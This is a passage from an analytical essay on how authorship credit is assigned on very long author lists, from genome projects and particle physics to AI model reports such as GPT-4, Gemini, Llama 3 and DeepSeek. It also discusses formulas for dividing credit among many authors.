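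Early data release held up well during the Human Genome Project, but the producers' claim to publish first did not. That claim relied on voluntary courtesy from the start, because some of those who agreed to *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* could not commit their funding agencies. Genome Biology (March 2003) reported that the US genome institute had drafted a new policy without the old exception for publication. In the draft, the institute asked producers to accept that some users would occasionally break scientific etiquette. Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019) notes that the Fort Lauderdale agreement never defined how people could use the data. Scientists argued for years over whether the agreement gave producers a right to publish first, and 50 co-authors revisited the question in a 2019 policy paper in *Science*.

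Data release has become less open where the data concern patients or volunteers. Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones (2017) observe in *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* that daily, unrestricted release has had to adapt to new constraints. The UK Biobank genomes, for instance, are available only to researchers with an approved project.

### Two disputed author lists

In May 2015 the journal *G3* published a study of a fruit-fly chromosome with 1,014 authors. According to WashU's *Massively parallel biology students*, 940 of them were undergraduates at 63 institutions. The list drew many comments on social media, and Nature's *Fruit-fly paper has 1,000 authors* (2015) covered the questions it raised about who deserves authorship.

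Sarah Elgin, who directed the teaching programme behind the study, replied that everyone listed had contributed enough to be a co-author, according to *Nature*'s report as relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2015). She told Genes to Genomes that many students working in parallel could solve problems that other methods could not, and that they learned to handle messy data and weigh different kinds of evidence. These are good reasons to run the project, but they don't establish that each student was an author. UKRIO's test, whether the work would have been meaningfully different without a person, is hard to apply here because the paper would probably have been much the same without any one student but could not have existed without the 940 as a group. Under the ICMJE criteria, it also matters whether each student reviewed and approved the text.

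The same doubt applies more strongly to a 2021 paper on Covid-19 and surgery. Guinness World Records' *Most authors on a single peer-reviewed academic paper* credits it with 15,025 authors in 116 countries. Hospitals followed every patient who had an operation during one week in October 2020, according to Western University's *GlobalSurg-COVIDSurg Week awarded the Guinness World Record*. The study covered more than 140,000 patients, or about nine per author. Someone who only recorded what happened to a few patients would not qualify as an author under the ICMJE criteria.

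The organisers' case is that hospitals needed evidence quickly and no small team could have collected it in 116 countries. The University of Edinburgh's *Covid-19 study scoops scientific world record* reports that the researchers recommended earlier vaccination for people awaiting planned surgery, which could prevent thousands of deaths. That justifies crediting the people who gathered the data, but not necessarily as authors. PubMed places Nepogodiev, Simoes and colleagues under two group names, the COVIDSurg and GlobalSurg Collaboratives. In MEDLINE's terms, most of the people counted in the world record for authors are collaborators, which seems a fairer description.

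### Physics and genomics compared

| | Particle physics (ATLAS and CMS) | Genomics |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a name | A period of service to the experiment, which then covers every physics paper | Work on a particular project; each consortium decides what is enough |
| What the order shows | Nothing about contribution: names are alphabetical, at CMS within each institution | Often who wrote the paper and where people worked; little about rank within a centre |
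| Who checks the work | Internal reviewers and the whole collaboration, then the journal; often a second experiment | The consortium's own quality tests, the journal's reviewers, and later users of the data |
| How data producers are rewarded | Authorship of every paper based on the data while they qualify | A place on the project's own paper, as author or collaborator, and citations when others use the data |

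Genomics depends more on outsiders to find mistakes. The UK Biobank team sequenced 1,175 samples twice and compared 177 pairs of identical twins, whose DNA should match almost perfectly. In the parts of the genome that are easiest to read, the twins' results disagreed in 0.036% of cases. Yukinori Okada and at least one anonymous expert reviewed the paper for *Nature*. But the team did not try to replicate its findings about genes and disease in another group of people, leaving that to other researchers. The two genome projects of 2001 were a little like the sister experiments at CERN, except that Celera built its genome partly from the public project's data, so the two could share errors.

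Genomics also gives technical staff less lasting credit than particle physics does. Someone who prepares DNA samples at the Sanger Institute may be named on the paper that announces the data but, unlike a physicist who calibrates the CMS detector, has no claim to authorship when an outside researcher uses those data to find the cause of a disease.

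## Machine learning from 2012 to 2023: from a few authors to the first long lists

Machine-learning researchers still worked in small teams long after particle physicists and geneticists had moved to larger ones. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote the 2012 paper that set off the current boom in AI. It described a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which recognised objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection far better than earlier programs could. The three trained the network in less than a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally made for video games. In 2023, Google named about 1,350 people in its report on the first Gemini models.

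### The small-team norm

The ImageNet paper followed the usual order. Krizhevsky, the doctoral student who did most of the programming, came first, and Hinton, his supervisor, came last. They presented the work at what is now called NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Reviewers there judge papers without knowing who wrote them, so byline position matters only after a paper is accepted. Doctoral students built their careers on first-author papers at these conferences, and universities and companies looked for such papers when hiring.

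Some indirect evidence links a long publication record to success in AI. In *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024) used 46,341 publications from 2000 to 2019 to predict which junior researchers would become "stars". A researcher's number of articles was among the three most useful predictors. But they measured success by scientific impact, not by jobs, so the result supports the custom only loosely.

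The norm already worked poorly when several people did equally important work. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next. All eight authors' names have an asterisk, and the footnote reads "Equal contribution. Listing order is random" before describing what each person did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the central idea, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer worked out several key parts of the design. Niki Parmar tested many variants. Llion Jones wrote the first version of the code, which Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez later replaced with a much better one.

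"Attention Is All You Need" gives equal credit in a footnote for building software and having the idea, which was more than software work usually received at the time. The eight names were listed in random order, so each author had a one in eight chance of coming first, but by convention researchers still cite the paper as "Vaswani et al."

Eight people could do all the work for "Attention Is All You Need" because it required little computing infrastructure and no data collection. They trained their models on one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest took three and a half days. Their training data was a standard set of translated sentences that other researchers had prepared.

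### GPT-3 and PaLM: the byline grows

The AI company OpenAI named six authors on its 2019 paper about the language model GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large, and had 31 authors. Asterisks mark the first four as equal contributors. Dario Amodei, who designed and led the research, is listed last.

The paper also has a detailed contribution statement. Six authors made OpenAI's computer clusters run the largest models efficiently, and another wrote fast code for the GPUs. Others studied fairness, malicious use and whether people could recognise the model's writing. Only ten of the 31 wrote the paper, and an eleventh edited its policy sections. The rest could meet the ICMJE criteria if they reviewed the draft critically, but the statement does not mention whether they did. In 2020, OpenAI listed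 the engineers who adapted the clusters for GPT-3 as authors but only thanked the wider infrastructure and supercomputing teams.

Author lists at Google and its sister company DeepMind also grew. DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model (2021) had 80 authors, and Google's paper on PaLM (2022) had 67. The PaLM byline lists individuals in non-alphabetical order, starting with Aakanksha Chowdhery. The last three names include Jeff Dean and Slav Petrov, whom Google's *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) later listed among that project's overall leads. So a reader who knew the old custom could still make some sense of both ends of the list, though not of the 60 or so names in between. PaLM appeared in a journal in 2023 after peer review.

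The custom had broken down by 2023, when Google published its PaLM 2 report. The byline has 128 entries, arranged in three alphabetical runs of eight, 16 and 102 names, followed by two leaders. The runs look like ranks, as in Celera's genome paper, so Rohan Anil probably comes first among the top eight because of his surname. The third run seems to list one person twice, as "Vlad Feinberg" and "Vlad Fienber".

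### BIG-bench and BLOOM: published rules for entry

Two open collaborations had even longer author lists in 2022, and unlike the companies, they told people how to become authors. BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Anyone could propose a test, and the organisers offered co-authorship to people whose tests they accepted. About 450 people became authors this way or by helping to run the project. The byline is in alphabetical order by first name, as the long extract in the references of *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) shows. Aarohi Srivastava comes first, so researchers cite the paper as "Srivastava et al."

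This rule was easy to understand and check, but someone who wrote one small test got the same kind of place on the author list as someone who spent months organising the project.

BLOOM, a language model for 46 human languages, dealt with that problem by dividing its contributors into groups. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project behind it, the BigScience Workshop, and they formed 30 working groups. A French public grant paid for the computing. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, put the workshop's name in the byline and listed 391 different people below it, about a third of those who had registered. The paper explains how each of them qualified:

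- **Major contributors** (35 people) were those without whom BLOOM would not have happened, those who spent more than 20% of their time on the project, or both. Their order is random, except that Teven Le Scao is deliberately first.
- **Contributors to one part of the work** appear under nine headings, such as dataset, engineering and evaluation. One person can appear under several. The order is alphabetical by first name, except that Thomas Wolf is deliberately last under "Organization".

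A researcher who gave BLOOM two days a week would count as a major contributor, whatever came of the work. A linguist who spent a weekend writing instructions for the model would appear under "Prompt Engineering". Like the service requirement at CMS, the 20% threshold measures time, which people can record but which is a weak measure of results. The other test, whether the model would have existed without someone, is a stricter version of UKRIO's question and requires judgement.

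The BLOOM paper lists Rémi Lacroix as an author in its engineering group and also acknowledges him as a member of the team at the French computing centre where the model was trained. Someone in his position would usually have been acknowledged but not listed as an author.

### GPT-4 and Gemini: the company takes the byline

In March 2023 OpenAI used a collective byline for a commercial project, as BigScience had done for an open one. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) lists only OpenAI as its author and asks readers to cite it as "OpenAI (2023)". A contributor list at the end names about 280 people. The list is specific, although the report withholds the model's size and how OpenAI trained it.

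OpenAI sorted the list by area, such as pretraining, vision or deployment, and then by task, with names in alphabetical order. Core contributors also have job titles, such as "Throughput lead" or "Uptime and stability lead". One task is "Training run babysitting", which means watching the computation and stepping in when something goes wrong. Its main list has 24 names, including Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jakub Pachocki, who led pretraining overall. The night-shift engineer from the first section would be listed here, under a heading that describes his work.

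Assigning credit took OpenAI some effort, and a separate heading, "Authorship & credit attribution", lists David Farhi as the person who handled it. Even so, two people appear twice in the list of OpenAI staff who tried to make the model misbehave.

Google published its first Gemini report in December 2023 under the name "Gemini Team, Google". It had about 1,350 authors, according to the Ars Technica article *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers* (Edwards, 2025). Google sorted most of them by level instead of by task. A lead was responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, a core contributor had "significant impact throughout the project", and a contributor was partly involved. The heads of the whole project are listed last, much as senior authors are in a small team's byline.

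Leads have a task beside their names, such as data, safety or infrastructure, but core contributors and contributors do not. Google states that everyone at the same level contributed equally and that their order is random. This can't be literally true of hundreds of people, though the Transformer team could plausibly say it about eight who had worked closely together. Google co-founder Sergey Brin is listed as a core contributor, with no indication of what he did.

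Chowdhery, the first author of PaLM, is also in that group. According to the acknowledgements, she and eight others led the preparation of the report. In a small team, this work would normally have put them near the front of the byline.

### Why a large model needs so many people

Part of the growth in author lists comes from the size of the machines. If chips fail independently and each runs for an average of *T* hours between failures, a system of *N* chips has a failure about every *T*/*N* hours. If each chip failed once in ten years on average, a machine with eight chips, like the one that trained the Transformer, would run for about 15 months between failures, while a system with 4,096 would have one roughly every 21 hours. Google groups its own AI chips in units of 4,096 and used several such units, in more than one data centre, to train the largest Gemini model.

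Some failures are also hard to notice, because a faulty chip may produce a wrong number without reporting an error. The Gemini Team expected this to affect training every week or two. Engineers found such chips by repeating the same computation exactly and comparing the results. They also kept spare chips ready and stored extra copies of the model in memory to resume training quickly after a failure. For the largest training job, these measures raised the share of time spent on useful new work from 85% to 97%. Most of the people responsible were probably not doing machine-learning research in the usual sense.

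Mistakes also become too expensive to undo. The GPT-3 team tried to remove passages from its training data that also appeared in its planned tests, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team found the bug only after training, when it could not afford to start again, so it had to measure the effect on its results and drop several tests from the paper. The Transformer team could have retrained its largest model in half a week. When a team has only one attempt, it makes sense to have more people check the data, code and hardware beforehand.

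The rest of the growth comes from turning a model into a product. Before releasing its Gemini Advanced service, Google had 164 employees in 24 countries check it for safety problems and test how it behaved in conversation. The table divides the whole job into eight parts and compares how small teams usually credited each part with how OpenAI credited it for GPT-4.

| Job | What people do | Credit in a small team | Credit for GPT-4 |
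|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Find, license and filter text; remove duplicates | Authorship, or a citation if someone else made the dataset | Named under data |
| Hardware | Connect thousands of chips; find faulty ones | None, or thanks | OpenAI's staff named; Microsoft's teams thanked without names |
| Training infrastructure | Write software that spreads the model over many chips and recovers from failures | Authorship for code written for the paper; usually none for shared tools | Named, including those who watched the training run |
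| Pretraining | Choose the design and settings; train the model to predict text | Authorship, often first place | Named, with titles for the leads |
| Post-training | Use people's examples and ratings to make the model helpful and safer | Authorship for researchers; none for the people who rate answers | Researchers and managers named; raters not |
| Evaluation | Test what the model can do | Authorship | Named by type of test |
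| Safety testing | Look for harmful answers and uses | Often no such work; authorship if it was part of the study | Staff named; about 40 outside testers thanked by name |
| Release | Run the model for users; watch for misuse; handle law and publicity | None | Named, including lawyers and press staff |

The older norm mainly left out the people who worked on hardware, shared tools and release. This did little harm when a team could buy one machine and publish its results without offering the model to the public. Even the long lists still leave out the people who rate a model's answers, although post-training depends on them.

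### Overdue credit or a staff list?

One can read these lists as a late correction. In 2020 the GPT-3 paper thanked OpenAI's infrastructure and supercomputing teams "for making it possible to train models at this scale". If that was true, the work would have been very different without those teams, and by UKRIO's test many of their members had a good claim to authorship. The paper thanked Michael Petrov, for example, for helping to run evaluations on OpenAI's machines, and three years later OpenAI listed him as its lead for hardware correctness. ATLAS lists all its qualified members for much the same reason.

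The other reading is that companies have replaced authorship with a list of staff. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 includes four people under "Legal" and 14 under "Communications", as well as others who dealt with contracts and finance. They may have been necessary to the release, but under the ICMJE criteria, administrative support does not make anyone an author. OpenAI nevertheless calls all these groups "author lists". Edwards similarly asks whether Google's long lists reflect how researchers now work or just unusual generosity with credit.

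Google's author lists seem to have grown in large part because the company became more generous with credit. It named 128 people for PaLM 2 and about 1,350 for Gemini in the same year. Gemini was a larger project that also handled images and sound, but the work is unlikely to have grown tenfold. Google had also started to count more kinds of work, and the Gemini list includes many people who worked on the chatbot app and not only on the models.

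The two companies also differed in whom they named. OpenAI named its lawyers, while Google thanked its legal team as a group, as it did the team that keeps its machine-learning systems running. The night-shift engineer might therefore have been named at OpenAI but not at Google for similar work. Neither company published a threshold like BLOOM's 20% or a service requirement like the one at CMS. Google's definition of a core contributor depends on "significant impact", which is as vague as ICMJE's "substantial contribution".

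Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different people on the same list. The engineers who kept the training runs going deserved more credit than small-team customs gave them, while the press officers are listed because they were on staff. Readers can usually tell the two groups apart in the GPT-4 list because OpenAI names their tasks. In the Gemini list, they can do this for the leads but not for most of the others. Google has continued to name its contributors, for instance in a long alphabetical list in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026).

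Researchers who would once have been first authors gave up the most. The Gopher paper listed Jack Rae first among its 80 authors in 2021. In 2023 he appeared on OpenAI's list as the lead for running research benchmarks and on Google's as one of hundreds of core contributors in random order. Like Chowdhery, he was among the nine people who led the preparation of the Gemini report, but this is listed only in the acknowledgements.

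## 2024 to 2026: how each lab decides who is listed

After OpenAI and Google moved their staff into long contributor lists in 2023, other companies published their own. Each company set its own rules for whom to include, in what order and with what description, and several changed those rules from one model to the next.

### What the averages hide

Most papers in computer science still have only a few authors, though the number has grown steadily. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) analysed 17 million journal articles from Semantic Scholar, a free database of research. The average computer science article had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. The study used a trimmed mean, which ignores the longest author lists so that a few enormous papers don't distort the figures. Its average therefore describes ordinary articles well but can't show what happened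 to reports on leading models. The study also covers only items the database labels as journal articles, while machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that gift authorship explains part of the growth. They gave each paper one unit of credit, split it equally among its authors and added up each researcher's share for the year. The average total fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, although better tools had made collaboration easier. This is weak evidence of gift authorship, because the average is the number of papers divided by the number of different authors. It falls whenever more people publish only occasionally, whether or not they earned their authorship. The study's comparison of five journals is more useful. Author numbers rose even in *Artificial Intelligence* and a journal on information theory, which mostly publish work from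 a single discipline, so interdisciplinary projects cannot explain the whole increase.

A second study included papers with long author lists in its averages. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to sort them by the authors' institutions. Papers written entirely by people in industry had an average of 4.6 authors in 2021, 8.0 in 2024 and 7.7 in 2025. The average for purely academic papers rose much less, from 3.8 to 4.8.

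The industry average rose partly because a few lists became very long. The study reports a standard error for each average, which is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely team sizes vary) divided by the square root of the number of papers. For the 1,902 industry papers of 2024 the standard error is 0.78, so the standard deviation is

0.78 × √1,902 ≈ 34 authors.

The same calculation gives about 3 authors for industry papers in 2021, and still about 3 for academic papers in 2024. A standard deviation four times the average means that most papers have small teams and a handful have hundreds of names. A single report with 3,295 authors would raise the average for all 2,594 industry papers from 2025 by about 1.3.

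The exact industry figures are also uncertain, because the program left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified. When Maganur and Kejriwal redistributed the unclassified papers using small, hand-checked samples, the industry average for 2024 dropped from 8.0 to 6.8.

### Who gets on the list

Meta published an unusually clear rule in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a family of models that anyone can download. Core contributors had worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's duration, and contributors for at least one fifth. *AI Hyperauthorship*, a post on the language blog Language Log, counted 222 names under core contributors and 311 under contributors, 533 in all. The number of people may be slightly lower, since Shaun Lindsay and Shuqiang Zhang each appear twice.

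If the project had lasted a year, the thresholds would have been eight months and about ten weeks. BLOOM's organisers had also measured time, but they used the share of a person's working time that went to the project, whereas Meta used the share of the project's duration that the person was there for. Read literally, Meta's rule would make someone a core contributor for working on Llama 3 one day a week throughout the project, while someone who worked on it full-time for the last seven months of a one-year project would only be a contributor.

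The rule replaced a ranking by position. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had listed fewer than 70 people in four groups: two for leadership, one for core contributors and one for other contributors. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the leadership groups and thanked nine senior people, including its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, in the acknowledgements. That fits the ICMJE view that general supervision does not make someone an author, although one of the nine, Ahmad Al-Dahle, is also listed as a core contributor. Meta thanked about 180 other people for "helpful contributions".

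A company can check a rule based on time worked against its staff records, which makes it harder to add names as favours. But the rule doesn't measure what people achieved, so an engineer who joined for a month and found a bug that would have ruined the model would get thanks at most.

Google kept the levels from its first Gemini report for some later projects. *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), a report on an image generator, again defines core contributors by their impact and adds a third level for advisors, who gave guidance and expertise. Unlike Meta's rule, this system allows for differences in impact, but the report does not explain who judged the impact or how.

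Alibaba credited a narrower group for Qwen3-VL, a model that works with images as well as text. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) name 64 people, all as core contributors, and thank seven other teams for their support by naming only each team's leader. The report doesn't name the other members of those teams, even if they spent longer on the model than some of the 64.

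### What the lists say about people's work

The Chinese company DeepSeek usually groups people by the type of work they do. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists technical staff under "Research & Engineering". A month later, DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 ranked people as core contributors and contributors. By the end of 2025, the company was grouping people by type of work again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses three headings: "Research & Engineering", "Data Annotation" and "Business & Compliance". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses the first and last of these.

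The annotation heading is valuable because annotators, who label or write examples for a model to learn from, are rarely named. DeepSeek-V3.2 names at least 18 of them in the same author list as the researchers.

DeepSeek's headings are too broad to show what any one person did, and nothing indicates who led the work. The V3 report lists the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, alphabetically under "Research & Engineering". Jianzhong Guo is under "Research & Engineering" for V3 and "Business & Compliance" for V3.2, which could mean that he changed jobs, that DeepSeek reclassified his job, or that two people share the name.

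Reports on smaller projects describe people's work in more detail:

- **ByteDance:** Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Coder*, a report on models for writing software, sort people under specific tasks such as "Data Quality Filter", "Long-Context Training" and "Evaluation". One person can appear under several of them.
- **StepFun:** Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, divide 67 people into research and data, evaluation, infrastructure and project sponsors. They also give email addresses for two people whom readers can contact.
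- **Google:** Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a paper on testing AI systems that search the web, explain in sentences what each of 21 authors did. Three designed the benchmark and ran all the reported experiments, four organised the project, nine helped with early experiments and data collection, and five senior people sponsored it and gave technical guidance.

The Google paper also says that all its authors, including the five sponsors, wrote parts of the report. Sponsorship alone would not have made them authors under the ICMJE criteria. The paper thanks its expert annotators without naming them, so it gives annotators less credit than DeepSeek's much longer list does.

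The same companies give less detail about the contributors to their most important models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists names under the single heading "Contributors", without the levels used in the first Gemini report. OpenAI named people by task for GPT-4. Two years later, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a report on two models that anyone can download, listed contributors alphabetically by surname, without tasks. Jakub Pachocki, whom the GPT-4 list identified as the overall lead for pretraining, appears between Alex Nichol and Alex Paino.

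ByteDance has moved in the same direction. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) listed 16 core contributors separately from a much longer list of contributors, and *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept the two levels a month later. But the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Bytedance Seed, 2026) has one list, ordered by first name. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) is also ordered by first name, with more than 130 people between Cheng Chen and Jianguo Mao alone.

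Size is part of the explanation, since a paragraph can cover 21 people but not 3,295. But OpenAI credited about 280 people with specific tasks for GPT-4, so size doesn't explain everything. A company may also prefer not to rank its staff in public or reveal how it divides its teams. Whatever the reason, readers lose useful information. Meta, for example, had a separate team prepare Llama 3's training data so that the people building the model could not let test questions slip in. It also restricted the model's human evaluations to a few researchers who did not work on the model. Meta considered such decisions pivotal, but its list does not identify either group, so outsiders can't use it to check that they were separate.

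### Hidden messages, aliases and mangled citations

Gemini 2.5 gives no levels or tasks, and the order of its names would mislead readers looking for clues about contributions. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica counted 3,295 names in the report. The initials of the first 43 first names, starting with Gheorghe Comanici, Eric Bieber and Mike Schaekermann, spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash" (Flash is one of the models).

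The Gemini 2.5 report orders its first 43 names so that their initials spell a message. Google may have chosen these 43 from people who contributed a great deal, but the list doesn't show this. The remaining names are in no apparent order. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appears in the middle, whereas the first Gemini report put the heads of the project at the end. Anyone who cites the report by its first author will credit Comanici as if he had led the work.

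Ordering by first name creates similar accidents. One paper's bibliography, noted on Language Log, printed 65 names for the Llama 3 report before ending with "and et al." Abhimanyu Dubey came first there, but the report's own list now begins with Aaron Grattafiori. Researchers therefore cite the same report under two different names, and neither man was listed first because of what he contributed.

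Bibliographies can also omit information that a company provided. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper about further training of DeepSeek's models, cites DeepSeek-V3 with all its authors in a single alphabetical list. The list doesn't distinguish the researchers from Bei Feng, whom DeepSeek-V3.2 lists as an annotator, or Dongjie Ji, whom it lists under business and compliance. Shengfeng Ye appears twice in a row, and a reader cannot tell whether this is a mistake or two people with the same name. DeepSeek avoids the problem in its V4 bibliography by citing its earlier reports under the company's name.

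Putting a corporate byline before individual names can lead to citation errors. The same bibliography credits Google's Gemma 2 report to "G. T. M. Riviere". The first author is Morgane Riviere, and "G. T." apparently comes from "Gemma Team", which a program must have read as two of her initials.

Some contributors are hard to identify even in the original. DeepSeek prints several names with initials only, such as "H. Zhang", which could belong to thousands of people. ByteDance's Seed1.8 lists some people under internal aliases, the names they use inside the company, and Seed1.5-VL had already included a note about this practice in 2025. Neither report marks which names are aliases. An alias makes it harder for a rival to recruit someone, but also for that person to show an outsider that the work was theirs.

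DeepSeek and ByteDance are more generous to people who leave. Several of their reports keep former employees on the list and mark them with an asterisk, as Baylor College of Medicine did on the human genome paper. Those marked in DeepSeek-V3 include Fuli Luo and Huajian Xin. This protects credit for people who did their share of the work but left before publication. CMS also protects former members by letting them sign papers for a fixed period after they leave.

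### Unsigned cards and a missing report

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 each list hundreds of people. Anthropic issues its Claude system cards under the company's name and does not list authors. Someone who designed a safety test for a Claude model therefore cannot use the card to show their contribution, and a reader with a question about the test cannot see who ran it.

Anthropic's research papers, by contrast, name individuals in the byline. Its 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a way of training a model with feedback from another AI model, has 51 authors. The first five, beginning with Yuntao Bai, are not in alphabetical order. The next 38 are in alphabetical order by first name, from Andy Jones to Tristan Hume. The last eight include several of the company's founders and end with Jared Kaplan. The order at both ends of the list thus partly follows the custom of small teams.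 An Anthropic researcher can be the first author of a paper in the conventional sense but receive no visible credit for a system card.

Meta seems not to have published a technical report for Llama 4. It announced the models in April 2025 with a blog post and published model cards, which are shorter descriptions of a model and its test results. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects what was publicly known about the models, cites the announcement, model cards, documentation and licence, but no technical report from Meta.

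The Llama 4 paper's title and layout make it look like Meta's successor to the Llama 3 report, but according to a footnote it is an independent summary and "not an official Meta publication". The first page names no one and refers readers to an appendix, where the author list includes hundreds of Meta's Llama contributors. The people who built Llama 4 are therefore listed as authors on a document compiled by outsiders, who aren't identified on the first page. If the Meta staff never approved the text, none of them meets the ICMJE criteria for authorship of it, however much they contributed to the models.

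### The rules compared, and one engineer

The table shows the reports whose lists differ most clearly. "None stated" means that the list gives no minimum amount of work for inclusion.

| Document | Date | Names | Entry rule | Order | Roles stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | 533 | Two thirds of the project's duration for core contributors; one fifth for contributors | First name, within each level | No |
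| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | More than 100 | None stated | First name, within each heading | Broad type of work |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 3,295 | None stated | A hidden message, then no visible order | No |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | More than 90 | None stated | Surname | No |
| Qwen3-VL | November 2025 | 64 | "Core contributor", not defined | Surname | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 100 | None stated | First name, within each heading | Broad type of work, including annotation |
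| Step-DeepResearch | December 2025 | 67 | None stated | First name, within each function | Function |
| DeepSearchQA | January 2026 | 21 | None stated | Grouped by task | Yes, in sentences |
| Seed2.0 | July 2026 | More than 130 | None stated | First name | No |

Suppose an engineer spends three months of a one-year project cleaning training data. She writes programs that remove duplicate pages, broken text and copies of test questions, then moves to another team.

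Under Meta's rule for Llama 3, a researcher who worked on data filters for 25% of the project would be listed as a contributor, because her time falls between one fifth and two thirds of the total. If she had left after two months, or 17% of the project, she could at most have been named in the acknowledgements. The quality of her filters would make no difference in either case, and the list would not show that she worked on data.

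Google's definitions for Imagen 3 would probably also make her a contributor. She was not there "throughout the project", so she could not be a core contributor, but she was clearly "partially involved". Google sets no minimum time, so two months might have been enough. If she had worked on Gemini 2.5 instead, she would have been one of 3,295 names listed without levels.

DeepSeek's headings for V3.2 group people by the kind of work they did. Someone who wrote programs for the model for three months would probably be listed under "Research & Engineering". A colleague who corrected examples by hand would be under "Data Annotation", even if the two had worked on the same problem. The list would not show how long the programmer stayed. Her name would get an asterisk if she left DeepSeek, but probably not if she moved to another team inside the company.

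None of the three rules requires her to have read or approved the report, so listing her would not show that she meets the ICMJE criteria. The rules also don't record that she cleaned the data, which is the contribution she could most easily explain to someone else. Seed-Coder's list would have recorded this, most likely by naming her under "Data Quality Filter".

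## What a place on a long list is worth

The engineer who cleaned training data could list the Gemini 2.5 report on her CV as a publication. Universities, funders and ranking companies often score publications numerically. Because the report has 3,295 names on it, her score depends almost entirely on how they count shared authorship.

### Three ways to divide a paper

Three common formulas give credit for a paper with *N* authors:

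| Method | Credit for the author in place *i* | Three authors | 3,295 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Fractional counting | 1/*N* | 33% each | 0.03% each |
| Harmonic counting | (1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*) | 55%, 27% and 18% | 11.5% for the first, 5.8% for the second, 0.0035% for the last |

People usually use full counting when they glance at a CV. Google Scholar, a search service with a profile for each researcher, adds up citations the same way. Under full counting, the engineer would get as much credit as someone who wrote a paper alone, and the report would count as 3,295 papers in total.

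Fractional counting splits one credit equally among everyone listed on a paper, so adding names no longer increases the total. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth counted this way when they looked for signs of gift authorship. But the engineer would now need to appear on 3,295 reports with author lists this long to match one solo paper. A colleague who had led part of the project for a year would get the same 0.03% of a credit as she got for three months' work.

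Harmonic counting uses the order of names to tell the two apart. The second author gets half as much credit as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. For 3,295 authors, the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/3,295 is about 8.68, so the first author gets 1/8.68, or 11.5%, of the credit. The formula makes some sense for a three-person paper in a field that ranks authors by contribution, but it gives the least credit to a supervisor listed last by custom.

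The results are absurd for Gemini 2.5. Gheorghe Comanici would get 380 times an equal share because Google needed a first name beginning with G to start the list's hidden message. The 43 people whose initials spell that message would together get just over half of the credit. Demis Hassabis, who is somewhere in the middle of the list, would get about 0.007%.

A random order doesn't help either. Each person has the same chance of landing in every place, so the expected share is 1/*N*, as in fractional counting, and any difference from that is luck. Alphabetical order is worse because the same people gain every time. Harmonic counting would have made Georges Aad one of the most productive physicists in the world because his surname put him first on many ATLAS papers.

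### Comparing work with recognition

If the order of names doesn't record who did the work, no formula can recover it. Some researchers have therefore looked for traces of work in the files behind the papers. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used LaTeX, the typesetting system in which most mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists write. LaTeX users define their own abbreviations, called macros, for symbols they need often, and they tend to carry these from one paper to the next. The method has three steps:

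1. Collect the macros that each author has used in earlier papers.
2. In a joint paper, credit each macro to every author who has used it before.
3. Divide each author's count by the total for all the authors.

In a paper by Huber and Lindner, for example, 8 macros matched Huber's record and 40 matched Lindner's, so the method gives Huber one sixth of the writing and Lindner five sixths. Pei and colleagues collected the files of 1.6 million preprints and could estimate shares for 730,914 of them.

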